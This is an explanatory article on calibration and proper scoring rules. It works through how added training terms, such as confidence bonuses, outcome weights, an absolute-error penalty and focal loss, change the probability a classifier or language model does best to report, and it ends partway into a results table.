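# How added training objectives break a model's incentive to report calibrated probabilities

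## Calibration, and scores that reward an honest probability

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days for which she gives an 80% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other probability she states. The same standard applies to a program that attaches a probability to a diagnosis, or to a chatbot that adds "I'm 80% sure" to an answer. Calibration matters to anyone who relies on these probabilities to decide whether to act.

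To train a machine-learning model, developers choose an objective, a rule that scores each output (a loss if lower is better, a reward if higher is better), and adjust the model to get the best average score they can. Only some objectives give the best average score when the model reports the true probability. Developers also often add terms for reasons that have little to do with probability, such as accuracy or helpfulness. How far users can trust a model's probabilities therefore depends partly on which report scores best under the whole objective.

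### What to pay a forecaster who believes 80%

Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain tomorrow is 80%. Her employer wants her to report that number, but can base her pay only on what she reports and whether it rains.

An employer could pay a forecaster a fixed fee whenever she reports above 50% and it rains, or below 50% and it stays dry. If she believes rain is 80% likely, she expects to collect the fee with probability 0.8 whether she reports 51%, 80% or 100%, so the fee gives her no reason to choose 80% over the others. Paying her in proportion to the probability she gave to what happened is worse, because it rewards exaggeration. If she reports *q*, she expects 0.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) = 0.2 + 0.6*q*, which is highest when *q* is 1, so she should report 100%. A colleague who believes rain is 55% likely should also report 100%, and the employer can no longer tell their beliefs apart.

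This was a practical worry at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained of forecasters "hedging" or "playing the system", since working out the effect of a forecast on the score is often easier than working out the weather. His remedy was to charge for squared error. In its usual modern form the Brier score is (*q* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower is better. If the true probability is *p*, the expected score of a report *q* is

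*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *q*² − 2*pq* + *p*

= (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Only the squared term depends on the report, and it is zero when *q* = *p* and positive everywhere else. The remaining term, *p*(1 − *p*), measures how unpredictable the event is. Small departures from *p* add little to the expected penalty (0.0025 for a report five percentage points off), so adding a fairly weak competing incentive to the score is enough to move the best report away from *p*.

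A scoring rule is a formula that scores a reported probability against the outcome. It is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The squared-error charge is strictly proper. The fixed fee is proper but not strictly so, because the true probability only ties for best, and the proportional payment is not proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) write in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that a strictly proper score gives a forecaster no incentive to report anything but her true belief. Her honest report can still be miscalibrated, since her belief may be wrong.

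The other strictly proper score that matters in machine learning is the log score, the logarithm of the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred. Its negative is the cross-entropy loss, which is −log *q* if the event occurs and −log(1 − *q*) if it does not. The expected loss is lowest where *p*/*q* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which holds only at *q* = *p*. As Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, minimising this loss amounts to maximum likelihood, the most common method of fitting a probability model. Much ordinary statistical fitting therefore already uses a strictly proper score, even when calibration is not the aim.

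### Eighty positives and twenty negatives

Komisarenko and Kull (2024), in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, use an example that makes the arithmetic concrete. One combination of features occurs 100 times in a training set, with 80 positive cases and 20 negative ones. A classifier must output the same probability for all 100, since it has nothing to distinguish them by. The average scores for three possible reports are:

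| Report | Brier score (lower is better) | Cross-entropy (lower is better) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.200 | 0.592 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 0.160 | 0.500 | 80% |
| 1.0 | 0.200 | infinite | 80% |

The classifier predicts "positive" in every row and is right 80 times, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one probability to another. Both strictly proper scores are best at 0.8, but they rank the other reports differently. The Brier score penalizes 0.6 and 1.0 equally, because each is 0.2 from the true probability. Cross-entropy is infinite for a report of 1.0 if even one case is negative. This difference matters because real models never reach the optimum exactly. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

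The best achievable Brier score in this example is 0.16, not 0. A Brier score is therefore hard to interpret on its own, since 0.16 could come from a perfect reporter on a noisy problem or a poor reporter on an easy one.

### Right for each case, or right on average

Writers use "calibrated" in a stronger and a weaker sense, and switch between them. In the stronger, pointwise sense, each report equals the true probability for that particular case. In the weaker, frequency sense, reports only have to match how often the outcome occurs, so 60% of all the cases given 0.6 turn out positive. Pointwise calibration implies frequency calibration, but not the reverse.

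*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) illustrates the gap with a classifier that gives each patient in a group a cancer risk of 0.6. Sixty per cent of them have cancer, so the classifier passes the frequency test. But the group may consist of two equally large subgroups, one in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do. The estimate of 0.6 is then wrong by 40 percentage points for every patient.

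The Brier score does reflect this. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use a known decomposition of strictly proper scores into a calibration loss (from reports that don't match the frequencies), a grouping loss (from giving the same report to cases with different true probabilities) and an irreducible loss. With subgroups of equal size, the patients' average Brier score is 0.24, made up of a calibration loss of 0, a grouping loss of 0.16 and an irreducible loss of 0.08. Two thirds of the score is therefore avoidable error that can't be detected by comparing reports with frequencies.

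Averaged over many cases, a strictly proper score is at its best only when the reported probability is right for practically every case, given the information in that case. This is calibration in the pointwise sense. Experimenters test frequencies instead, because the true probability of a single case can't be observed and generally can't be estimated from data. Poor calibration in the frequency sense proves that a model is away from the optimum of a strictly proper score, but a model can be well calibrated in that sense without having reached the optimum.

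The "true probability" also depends on what information the reporter has. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the chance that a language model will solve a problem, given only the question, from the chance that its answer is right, given the question, its reasoning and its answer. A model could correctly report 50% before it starts reasoning and 90% after it answers.

### Expected calibration error and the base-rate trick

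The usual measure of frequency calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). The experimenter sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. Here is an invented model that answers 100 questions and gets 70 right:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share |
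|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.020 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.11. All the gaps run the same way, so the model is overconfident throughout.

Now suppose the model reports 0.70 for every question. All 100 answers fall into one bin, confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, and the ECE is 0, but a user can't tell which answers to doubt. The model needs only a good estimate of the base rate (here, the overall share of correct answers) to do this. *JUCAL* (2026) describes a version for classifiers with many classes, in which replacing the top probability with the model's overall accuracy in every case reduces ECE to zero without changing accuracy.

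Two other measures expose the trick. One is the Brier score. The other is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For the 100 questions above:

| What the model reports | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.75 or 0.55, as in the table | 0.11 | 0.207 | 0.65 |
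| 0.70 for everything | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| 0.80, 0.70 or 0.45 instead | 0 | 0.193 | 0.65 |

The overconfident model has a slightly better Brier score than the uninformative one, despite its far worse ECE. Its overconfidence is also easy to correct by replacing each confidence with the accuracy of its bin, which brings ECE to 0 and leaves AUROC unchanged because the answers stay in the same order. This correction cannot improve the model that always reports 0.70.

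Brier had already made the comparison with rain. In ten forecasts with three wet days, a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42, against 0.19 for the forecasts actually issued. (His original formula adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its values are twice the modern ones.)

ECE is also hard to compare across models because it depends on accuracy as well as confidence. A model that reports 95% confidence in every answer has an ECE of 0.35 if it is right 60% of the time and 0.05 if it is right 90% of the time, though its confidence is equally uninformative in both cases. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.67 between calibration error and accuracy across mainstream language models and tasks. A training method that raises accuracy can therefore seem to improve calibration even if the model's confidence has not changed.

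### Two kinds of confidence in a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A base model has been trained only to predict text, by minimising cross-entropy on a very large collection of it. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good replies. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

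Researchers measure a model's confidence in two main ways. The first is answer probability, the probability the model assigns to an answer, which they read from the token probabilities or estimate by sampling. Sampling helps when an answer can be worded in many ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) samples repeated replies to a question, groups those that give the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and takes the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. The second is stated confidence, the probability or degree of confidence that the model writes in its reply.

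A base model's training objective affects its answer probabilities much more directly than its stated confidence. Cross-entropy is a strictly proper score for the next token, so it acts on answer probabilities fairly directly. If a base model put 70% on its favourite answers and they were right only 60% of the time, it could lower its loss by moving some probability elsewhere, and Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining should already have made such easy improvements. But the words "80% sure" are just text to predict. The loss depends on how much probability the model gave those words in that context, and it doesn't compare the 80% with how often the answer is right. A reward can include that comparison if the developer designs it to.

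A model's stated confidence can differ from its answer probability. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, measured both on the same questions for five small, instruction-tuned open models. On MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with ten options per question, average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above average answer probability. For Llama-3.2-3B, the ECE was 0.085 by answer probability and 0.625 by stated confidence. On easier tests, the gap was mostly small and went in either direction.

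Stated confidence and answer probability can also differ in how well they rank right answers above wrong ones. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward for correct answers only. On the kind of question it was trained for, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, while its answer probability had an AUROC of 0.72. Their ECEs were almost identical, at 0.37 and 0.36, so ECE alone would not have revealed the difference.

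Answer probability is not a fully reliable measure of confidence either, because it depends on the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. Across five models and four datasets, the average probability of the same answers was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. In 8 of the 20 model-dataset combinations, this change reversed whether stated confidence or answer probability had the lower ECE. A claim that a training method "ruined calibration" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which measure of confidence the experimenters used, and after what prompt.

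Developers publish little about their models' calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. OpenAI's earlier technical report on GPT-4 did include calibration results, from before and after training on human feedback.

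## What happens when another term is added to a proper score

A strictly proper score makes the true probability the best report as long as nothing else in the objective depends on what the model reports. Some of the bonuses, penalties and weights that developers add change the best report, and a short calculation before training shows which ones.

### Finding the optimal report

The optimal report is the probability *q* that gives the best expected value of the whole objective, including every added term. That expected value is the objective's value if the event happens, multiplied by the true probability *p*, plus its value if the event doesn't happen, multiplied by 1 − *p*. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same test to language models that answer a question and state a confidence.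 The expected reward for stating confidence *q* is *p*·*f*(*q*) + (1 − *p*)·*g*(*q*), where *p* is the probability that the answer is right, *f* is the reward for a right answer and *g* is the reward for a wrong one.

The calculation has to cover every *p* from 0 to 1. If the optimal report always equals *p*, the objective is still proper. If the optimal report differs from *p* but is unique to each *p*, anyone who knows the objective can recover *p* from the report. If several values of *p* share one optimal report, no later correction can recover which value produced it. The same objective can cause recoverable distortion in one part of the range and permanent loss of information in another.

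Statisticians call the optimal report a Bayes act. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, use it to repair improper scores. The forecaster states a probability, and the scorer works out the optimal report for someone with that belief and scores it instead. The forecaster then has no reason to exaggerate, because the scorer has already made any exaggeration that would improve her expected score. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) applies the same idea to decisions of almost any kind. The repaired score is proper, but it is strictly proper only if different beliefs lead to different optimal reports.

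### Additions that leave the truth optimal

Two proper scores for the same event can safely go together. The expected Brier score and the expected cross-entropy are both lowest at *q* = *p*, so their sum is too, whatever positive weights they carry. Gneiting and Raftery state this as a general rule, which also covers any added term that depends only on the outcome. A forecaster who gets an extra $10 whenever it rains has no reason to change her forecast, since she can't make it rain. (A language model chooses the answer as well as the confidence, so "the answer was right" is not wholly outside its control.)

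The sum of two proper scores is itself proper only if both apply to the same event. Suppose one Brier term compares a report with whether an answer is correct, which has probability 0.6. A second compares the same report with whether a human rater approves of the answer, which has probability 0.9. With equal weights, the optimal report is the average, 0.75, which matches neither probability. An answer with probabilities 0.7 and 0.8 would also get 0.75, so the report cannot distinguish the two answers, even though each term is strictly proper.

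Weights that depend only on the question are also harmless in principle. If a developer counts medical questions five times, both possible losses on a medical question grow fivefold, so the report with the lowest expected loss stays the same.

A format check, such as a penalty for any reply without a number between 0 and 1, doesn't affect the scores of valid reports, so it gives the model no reason to prefer one valid report over another. A stricter format can make reports less accurate. If the only valid reports are multiples of 0.1, the best report under the Brier score is the multiple nearest the true probability, so 0.58 and 0.62 are both reported as 0.6.

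### Paying for confidence

Now suppose a developer wants a model to sound more certain, and subtracts a bonus of *w* times the report from the Brier loss. The expected loss becomes

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*) − *wq*.

The expected loss has slope 2(*q* − *p*) − *w* in the reported probability *q*, where *p* is the true probability, so it is lowest at *q* = *p* + *w*/2. With *w* = 0.2, the model does best by reporting 0.1 above the true probability, up to a maximum of 1. It reports 0.7 when the true probability is 0.6, and 1 whenever the true probability is 0.9 or higher. Subtracting 0.1 recovers the true probability from any report below 1, but not from a report of 1, because a claim with a 10% chance of being false gets the same report as a certain one.

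Raising the reported probability from 0.6 to 0.7 worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.01 but increases the bonus by 0.02.

The same bonus does less harm when the underlying score is cross-entropy. The optimal report then satisfies *q* − *p* = *wq*(1 − *q*), so the shift shrinks as the report nears 0 or 1. With *w* = 0.2, a true probability of 0.6 is reported as about 0.65, and 0.95 as about 0.96. The optimal report for an uncertain event is never 1, because that would make the expected cross-entropy infinite. Whether an added term erases information can therefore depend on which proper score it is added to.

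A bonus with a threshold distorts only some reports. Suppose the developer gives a bonus of 0.05 for any report of at least 0.8, perhaps because a product displays only answers above that level. A model with a true probability *p* below 0.8 can report *p* and get no bonus, or it can report exactly 0.8, which earns the bonus but adds (0.8 − *p*)² to its expected Brier loss. Exaggerating improves the model's expected result whenever 0.8 − *p* is less than √0.05, or about 0.22. The model therefore reports exactly 0.8 for every true probability between about 0.58 and 0.8, and reports all others truthfully.

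Correcting the reports afterwards helps only a little. If the true probabilities in that range are evenly spread, replacing each 0.8 with 0.69 makes the group right on average, but claims with true probabilities of 0.59 and 0.79 still get the same number. Even a small threshold bonus distorts a wide range of reports, because the width of that range grows with the square root of the bonus. A bonus of 0.01 is enough to raise the report for a true probability of 0.7 to 0.8.

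### Counting some outcomes more than others

Machine-learning developers often give extra weight to a rare class, so that a model doesn't neglect the few fraudulent transactions among thousands of ordinary ones. This differs from weighting by question, because the weight depends on how the case turned out. If positive outcomes carry weight *a* and negative ones weight *b*, the expected Brier loss is *ap*(1 − *q*)² + *b*(1 − *p*)*q*², and the optimal report is

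*q* = *ap* / (*ap* + *b*(1 − *p*)).

The optimal report gives each outcome a probability proportional to its weight times its true probability. As Brehmer and Gneiting explain, the same holds for any strictly proper score, so switching to cross-entropy would not help. The weighting multiplies the odds of a positive, *p*/(1 − *p*), by *a*/*b*, where *a* and *b* are the weights on positives and negatives. If positives count three times as much as negatives, even odds become three to one, and a true probability of 0.5 is reported as 0.75.

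This distortion can be reversed by dividing the reported odds by three. But heavy weights push high probabilities closer together. If positives count twenty times and the model reports its confidence in whole percentages, the optimal report is 100% for every true probability above about 0.91, so those probabilities can no longer be told apart.

In the extreme case where *b* is zero, only positive outcomes count, so the optimal report is 1 for every *p* above zero. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) argues that public debate often judges forecasters this way, by asking after a disaster who predicted it, and that "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy." The paper compares two forecasters on 10,000 simulated observations. One makes the best possible forecast, and the other adds 2.5 to it every time. Over all the observations, the mean squared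 error was 0.67 for the first forecaster and 6.96 for the second. Over the largest 5% of observations, the errors were 2.12 and 1.61, so the biased forecaster scored better.

### The absolute-error penalty

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes adding −|report − outcome| to a language model's reward as a remedy for training that inflates confidence. The report is the probability the model gives to the option it selects, and the outcome is 1 if that option is correct and 0 if not. The added term is meant to reward calibration by penalizing the distance between the two, though the paper's experiments did not use it.

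When the true probability is 0.7, a report of 1 loses nothing in 70% of cases and 1 in 30%, for an expected reward of −0.30. The honest report of 0.7 loses 0.3 in 70% of cases and 0.7 in 30%, for an expected reward of −0.42. The penalty is improper because the overconfident report earns more than the honest one, even though the penalty was meant to prevent overconfidence.

In general, the expected penalty is *p* + *q*(1 − 2*p*), a straight line in *q*, so the best report is 1 if *p* is above one half and 0 if *p* is below. (If the selected option is always the most probable of four, its probability can't fall below 0.25, so the lowest report is 0.25 instead of 0.) Sahoo correctly notes that the penalty is lowest when confidence exactly matches correctness, but correctness is always 0 or 1, so a model that doesn't know which minimizes its expected penalty by reporting the more likely value.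 The penalty creates the same incentive as paying a forecaster in proportion to the probability she gave to what happened. Gneiting and Raftery call the corresponding score for continuous quantities improper "despite its intuitive appeal".

An improper term distorts reports less when it is combined with a proper score. If λ times the absolute error is added to the Brier score, the optimal report for a model that believes the probability is *p* becomes *p* + λ(*p* − ½), cut off at 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2, the model reports 0.7 as 0.74, which is easy to reverse. With λ = 1, it reports every probability above 0.75 as 1 and every probability below 0.25 as 0.

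Brehmer and Gneiting also study varying the exponent on the error. For a yes-or-no event, an exponent of 2 gives the Brier score, and the optimal report is the true probability. If the true probability is 0.7, the optimal report is about 0.84 with an exponent of 1.5 and about 0.60 with an exponent of 3. With any exponent above 1, each probability has a different optimal report, so the true probability can be recovered from the report. At 1 or below, the optimal report jumps to 0 or 1.

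The table gives the optimal report under each of these objectives:

| True probability | Brier + 0.2 × report as bonus | Brier + 0.05 bonus from 0.8 | Brier, positives count three times | Absolute error alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.75 | any |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1 |
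| 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1 |

### Forecasters with something else at stake

Economists and statisticians studied the same problem long before anyone trained a language model, because human forecasters usually care about more than their score. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane and Winkler, 1988; reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) analyses one version, in which an expert has other money at stake on the event she is forecasting. This stake can affect what she reports unless she values every dollar equally, in which case it has no effect because it depends only on the outcome.

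A farmer forecasts rain for a small fee set by the Brier score, and rain would ruin her harvest. If an extra dollar is worth three times as much to her after a ruined harvest, her fee matters three times as much when it rains. She is then in nearly the same position as a model trained with positives counted three times, and a 60% belief in rain should lead her to report about 82%. A model trained to maximise its average reward corresponds to a forecaster who values every dollar equally.

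An expert may also care what other people do with her forecast. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) models an expert who has preferences over the decision maker's actions, and describes a way to compensate her when the decision goes against those preferences. If the decision maker acts only on forecasts of at least 80%, and the expert would like him to act, she has the same incentive as under the threshold bonus in the earlier example.

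An expert who cares only about her score can still gain by lying if her forecast determines which event can be observed. Chen and colleagues credit Othman and Sandholm (2010) with noticing this, and give an example in which a company will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever forecasters think is more likely to make a profit. The current forecasts are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. An expert agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. The company will use a strictly proper score to pay her for how much she improves the forecast for the investment it makes, and will ignore the other forecast.

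If she reports honestly, the company chooses wind, and she earns zero because she didn't improve the wind forecast. If she corrects the solar forecast but claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and she expects to earn 2/9. She therefore gains by steering the company to what she believes is the worse investment, even though the score is strictly proper for each forecast taken separately. The test for the optimal report doesn't detect this incentive if it treats the event as fixed.

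Chen and colleagues prove that strict honesty here requires the company to choose every option with some probability above zero, including options it believes are bad. For example, it could choose the apparently worse investment 1% of the time and multiply the expert's score by 100 when it does, so that her expected payment for that forecast doesn't depend on how likely the company is to choose the investment. They also offer a cheaper alternative, in which the company asks a single expert only for a recommendation. The company can then always follow the advice, but it doesn't learn the probabilities.

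Contests also change incentives, because the prize depends on rank. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters who believe an event has probability 0.8 and 0.9, with the prize going to the better score. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports a probability above 0.9, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. People do act on such incentives. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results said he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

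Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a deterministic rule for picking the winner can be strictly truthful. There are only finitely many possible winners but infinitely many possible reports, so an honest report can't always be strictly better than every other report. They propose a lottery instead, in which a forecaster's chance of winning depends on her own proper score minus the average score of the others. The subtraction doesn't affect her incentive to report honestly because she can't influence the other scores.

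Dividing each forecaster's score by the total of everyone's scores changes the optimal report, because the total varies with the outcome and so the division gives some outcomes more weight than others. For example, two forecasters are scored by 1 minus the squared error, and each one's chance of winning is her share of the total. If both believe an event is 80% likely and one reports 80%, the other does best by reporting about 70%, because the total is smaller when the event doesn't occur, and each point then adds more to her share. Gneiting and Raftery report a similar fault in skill scores, which rescale a forecaster's average score against a reference forecast, although for the Brier skill score the benefit of misreporting fades as the number of forecasts grows.

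*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that forecasters may still misreport in long contests, and that they can do so by being too cautious. In one example, a forecaster knows that every event has a 90% chance of going a particular way, while her rivals know nothing and say 50%. If there are at least 32 events and her rivals stay close to their honest reports, she is more likely to win by reporting 70% than by reporting anything close to 90%. Her lead is so large that only an unusual run of surprises could make her lose, and moderate reports protect her against that. Monroe and colleagues also find that two contestants will both stay close to the truth if each is unsure enough about the other's reports.

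### When compatible terms compete

All these calculations assume that a model can adjust its report for each question separately. Real models can't, because the same limited set of parameters produces every report. So even if two terms have the same optimal report for every question, they may still move the parameters in different directions.

Suppose a small model can learn to distinguish two kinds of legal question or two kinds of medical question, but not both. Half the legal questions have a true probability of 0.5 and half 0.9; for medical questions the values are 0.5 and 0.7. Learning the legal distinction lowers the average Brier score on legal questions by 0.04, and learning the medical one lowers the average score on medical questions by 0.01. If the subjects are equally common and count equally, the model does best to learn the legal distinction and report 0.6 for every medical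 question. If the developer instead weights medical questions more than four times as heavily, the model does best to learn the medical distinction and report 0.7 for every legal question.

Question weights are harmless when a model can report freely, but here they determine which information it keeps. As with the cancer-risk classifier, tests that compare reported probabilities with observed frequencies would miss this loss of information, which appears only as grouping loss in the Brier score.

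When learning is limited, strictly proper scores with the same optimal report can also produce different models, because they penalize deviations from that report by different amounts. Tan and colleagues suggest choosing among such rewards deliberately when limited capacity or difficult training forces a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. In their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics questions, a Brier-based reward left stated confidence well calibrated, while another strictly proper reward, which penalizes overconfidence less than underconfidence, left the model overconfident.

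## Focal loss in image classifiers

A strictly proper loss makes the true probability the optimal report, yet image classifiers trained with one are often badly calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compares two networks trained with cross-entropy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, an old five-layer design, had an ECE of 0.049 on test images. A much newer 110-layer ResNet was right more often but had an ECE of 0.165, because its confidence was far above its accuracy. Making a ResNet deeper or wider tended to reduce its errors but worsen its calibration.

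Those networks date from 2017. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes some newer families of networks whose calibration worsens so slowly on unfamiliar kinds of images that their drop in accuracy is probably the bigger problem.

### How a proper loss leads to overconfidence

The 80 positives and 20 negatives in the earlier example had identical features, but photographs are rarely identical. A large network can tell all its training images apart, and each image has only one label, so a network that has memorised them gets the lowest cross-entropy by giving every label a probability of 1. This doesn't contradict the theory, because properness concerns the expected loss on new cases, while training minimises the average loss on the training images.

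Guo and colleagues saw signs of this late in the training of a 110-layer ResNet, when its cross-entropy on test images got worse while its test error fell from 29% to 27%. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, looked more closely at a 50-layer ResNet trained on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset. The network classified every training image correctly by the 300th pass through them, but its confidence in those classifications kept rising over the next 50 passes. Its loss on test images grew only for the ones it misclassified, as it became more confident in its mistakes.

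Guo and colleagues proposed a simple repair called temperature scaling. A classifier computes a score for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number, the temperature *T*, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 lowers the network's confidence and a temperature below 1 raises it. With two classes, *T* = 2 replaces the odds with their square root, so a confidence of 0.95 (odds of 19 to 1) becomes 0.81. The most probable class stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

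The developer picks *T* after training, usually by minimising cross-entropy on held-out images. The network hasn't memorised those images, so certainty no longer gives the lowest loss. For the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 0.165 to 0.013. A correction with thousands of parameters instead raised the ECE to 0.255, because it overfitted the held-out images. Mukhoti and colleagues note that temperature scaling doesn't calibrate a network for images unlike the held-out ones.

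### The optimal report under focal loss

Focal loss is cross-entropy multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the report improves. If *q* is the probability given to the correct class, the loss is

−(1 − *q*)^γ log *q*,

where the developer chooses γ. Setting γ to 0 gives ordinary cross-entropy.

Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017) introduced focal loss in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* to keep easy background examples from dominating a detector's training, a problem unrelated to calibration. Their detector checks around 100,000 locations in an image, and only a few contain an object. Suppose 100,000 background locations each get a correct probability of 0.99, while ten objects get only 0.1. Under cross-entropy, the background contributes a total loss of about 1,005 and the objects 23, so training mostly improves predictions that are already good. Under focal loss with γ = 2, the totals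 are about 0.1 and 19. Lin and colleagues found that γ = 2 worked best, but they judged their detectors on accuracy, which doesn't depend on whether the probabilities are calibrated.

The test for the optimal report shows that they are not. For a yes-or-no event with true probability *p*, the expected loss at γ = 2 is

−*p*(1 − *q*)² log *q* − (1 − *p*)*q*² log(1 − *q*).

With *p* = 0.8 again, the expected loss is 0.213 at the honest report of *q* = 0.8 and 0.173 at *q* = 0.5. Its minimum is 0.130, at *q* ≈ 0.63 (Komisarenko and Kull give around 0.62). The honest report therefore has a higher expected loss than a report of 0.5, which would carry no information.

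The reason is that the added factor acts as a weight on each outcome, and the weight depends on the report. Setting the slope of the expected loss to zero gives

*p* · φ(*q*)/*q* = (1 − *p*) · φ(1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*),

with φ(*v*) = (1 − *v*)^γ − γ*v*(1 − *v*)^(γ−1) log *v*.

The left side is the upward push on the report from cases where the event happens, and the right side is the downward push from cases where it doesn't. Under cross-entropy, φ is always 1, and the two sides balance at *q* = *p*. At *q* = 0.8 and γ = 2, the upward push falls to about 11% of its cross-entropy strength, while the downward push grows slightly. The report has to drop to 0.63 before the two sides balance.

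The same equation gives the optimal report for other probabilities:

| True probability | γ = 0 (cross-entropy) | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

### Recovering the true probability

Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, prove that focal loss is not strictly proper for any γ above 0 and any number of classes. Let *p*ᵢ be the true probability of class *i*, *q*ᵢ the reported probability, and φ(*q*ᵢ)/*q*ᵢ the rate at which the loss on an example of class *i* falls as *q*ᵢ rises. The reports must sum to 1, so at the optimum no small transfer of probability between classes can reduce the expected loss. This requires *p*ᵢ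 · φ(*q*ᵢ)/*q*ᵢ to be the same for every class. An honest report sets *q*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ, so it can be optimal only if φ(*p*ᵢ) is the same for every class. With γ = 2 and true probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, φ is 0.11 for the first class and 1.16 for the second, so the honest report is not optimal.

The same condition shows how to recover the true probabilities from the reported ones. Each true probability is proportional to *q*ᵢ/φ(*q*ᵢ), so anyone who knows γ can compute this ratio for every class and divide each ratio by their sum. For reports of 0.627 and 0.373 at γ = 2, the ratios are 1.75 and 0.44, which give true probabilities of 80% and 20%. Charoenphakdee and colleagues also prove that *q*/φ(*q*) always rises with *q*, so the reported probabilities rank the classes in the same order as the true ones. A network that reached the optimum would therefore classify as accurately as possible, and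 the true probabilities could be recovered exactly from its reports.

With two classes, the optimal report is underconfident unless the true probability is 0, 0.5 or 1. The same holds with more classes whenever the highest reported probability is above 0.5. With a thousand classes, none of them likely, the optimal report can be overconfident.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues tested the transformation on synthetic data with three classes, where they knew the true probabilities. Networks trained with focal loss were underconfident, as the theory predicts. The transformation removed almost all of the error in their probabilities, while temperature scaling left a large error.

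### Better calibration from an improper loss

On real images, though, focal loss often improved calibration. Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on 11 combinations of dataset and design. With γ = 3, focal loss gave a lower ECE than cross-entropy in ten of them, usually with similar accuracy. The table shows five of the combinations, with the temperature that gave the best calibration afterwards:

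| Data | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, Brier | ECE, focal (γ = 3) | Best *T*, cross-entropy | Best *T*, focal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
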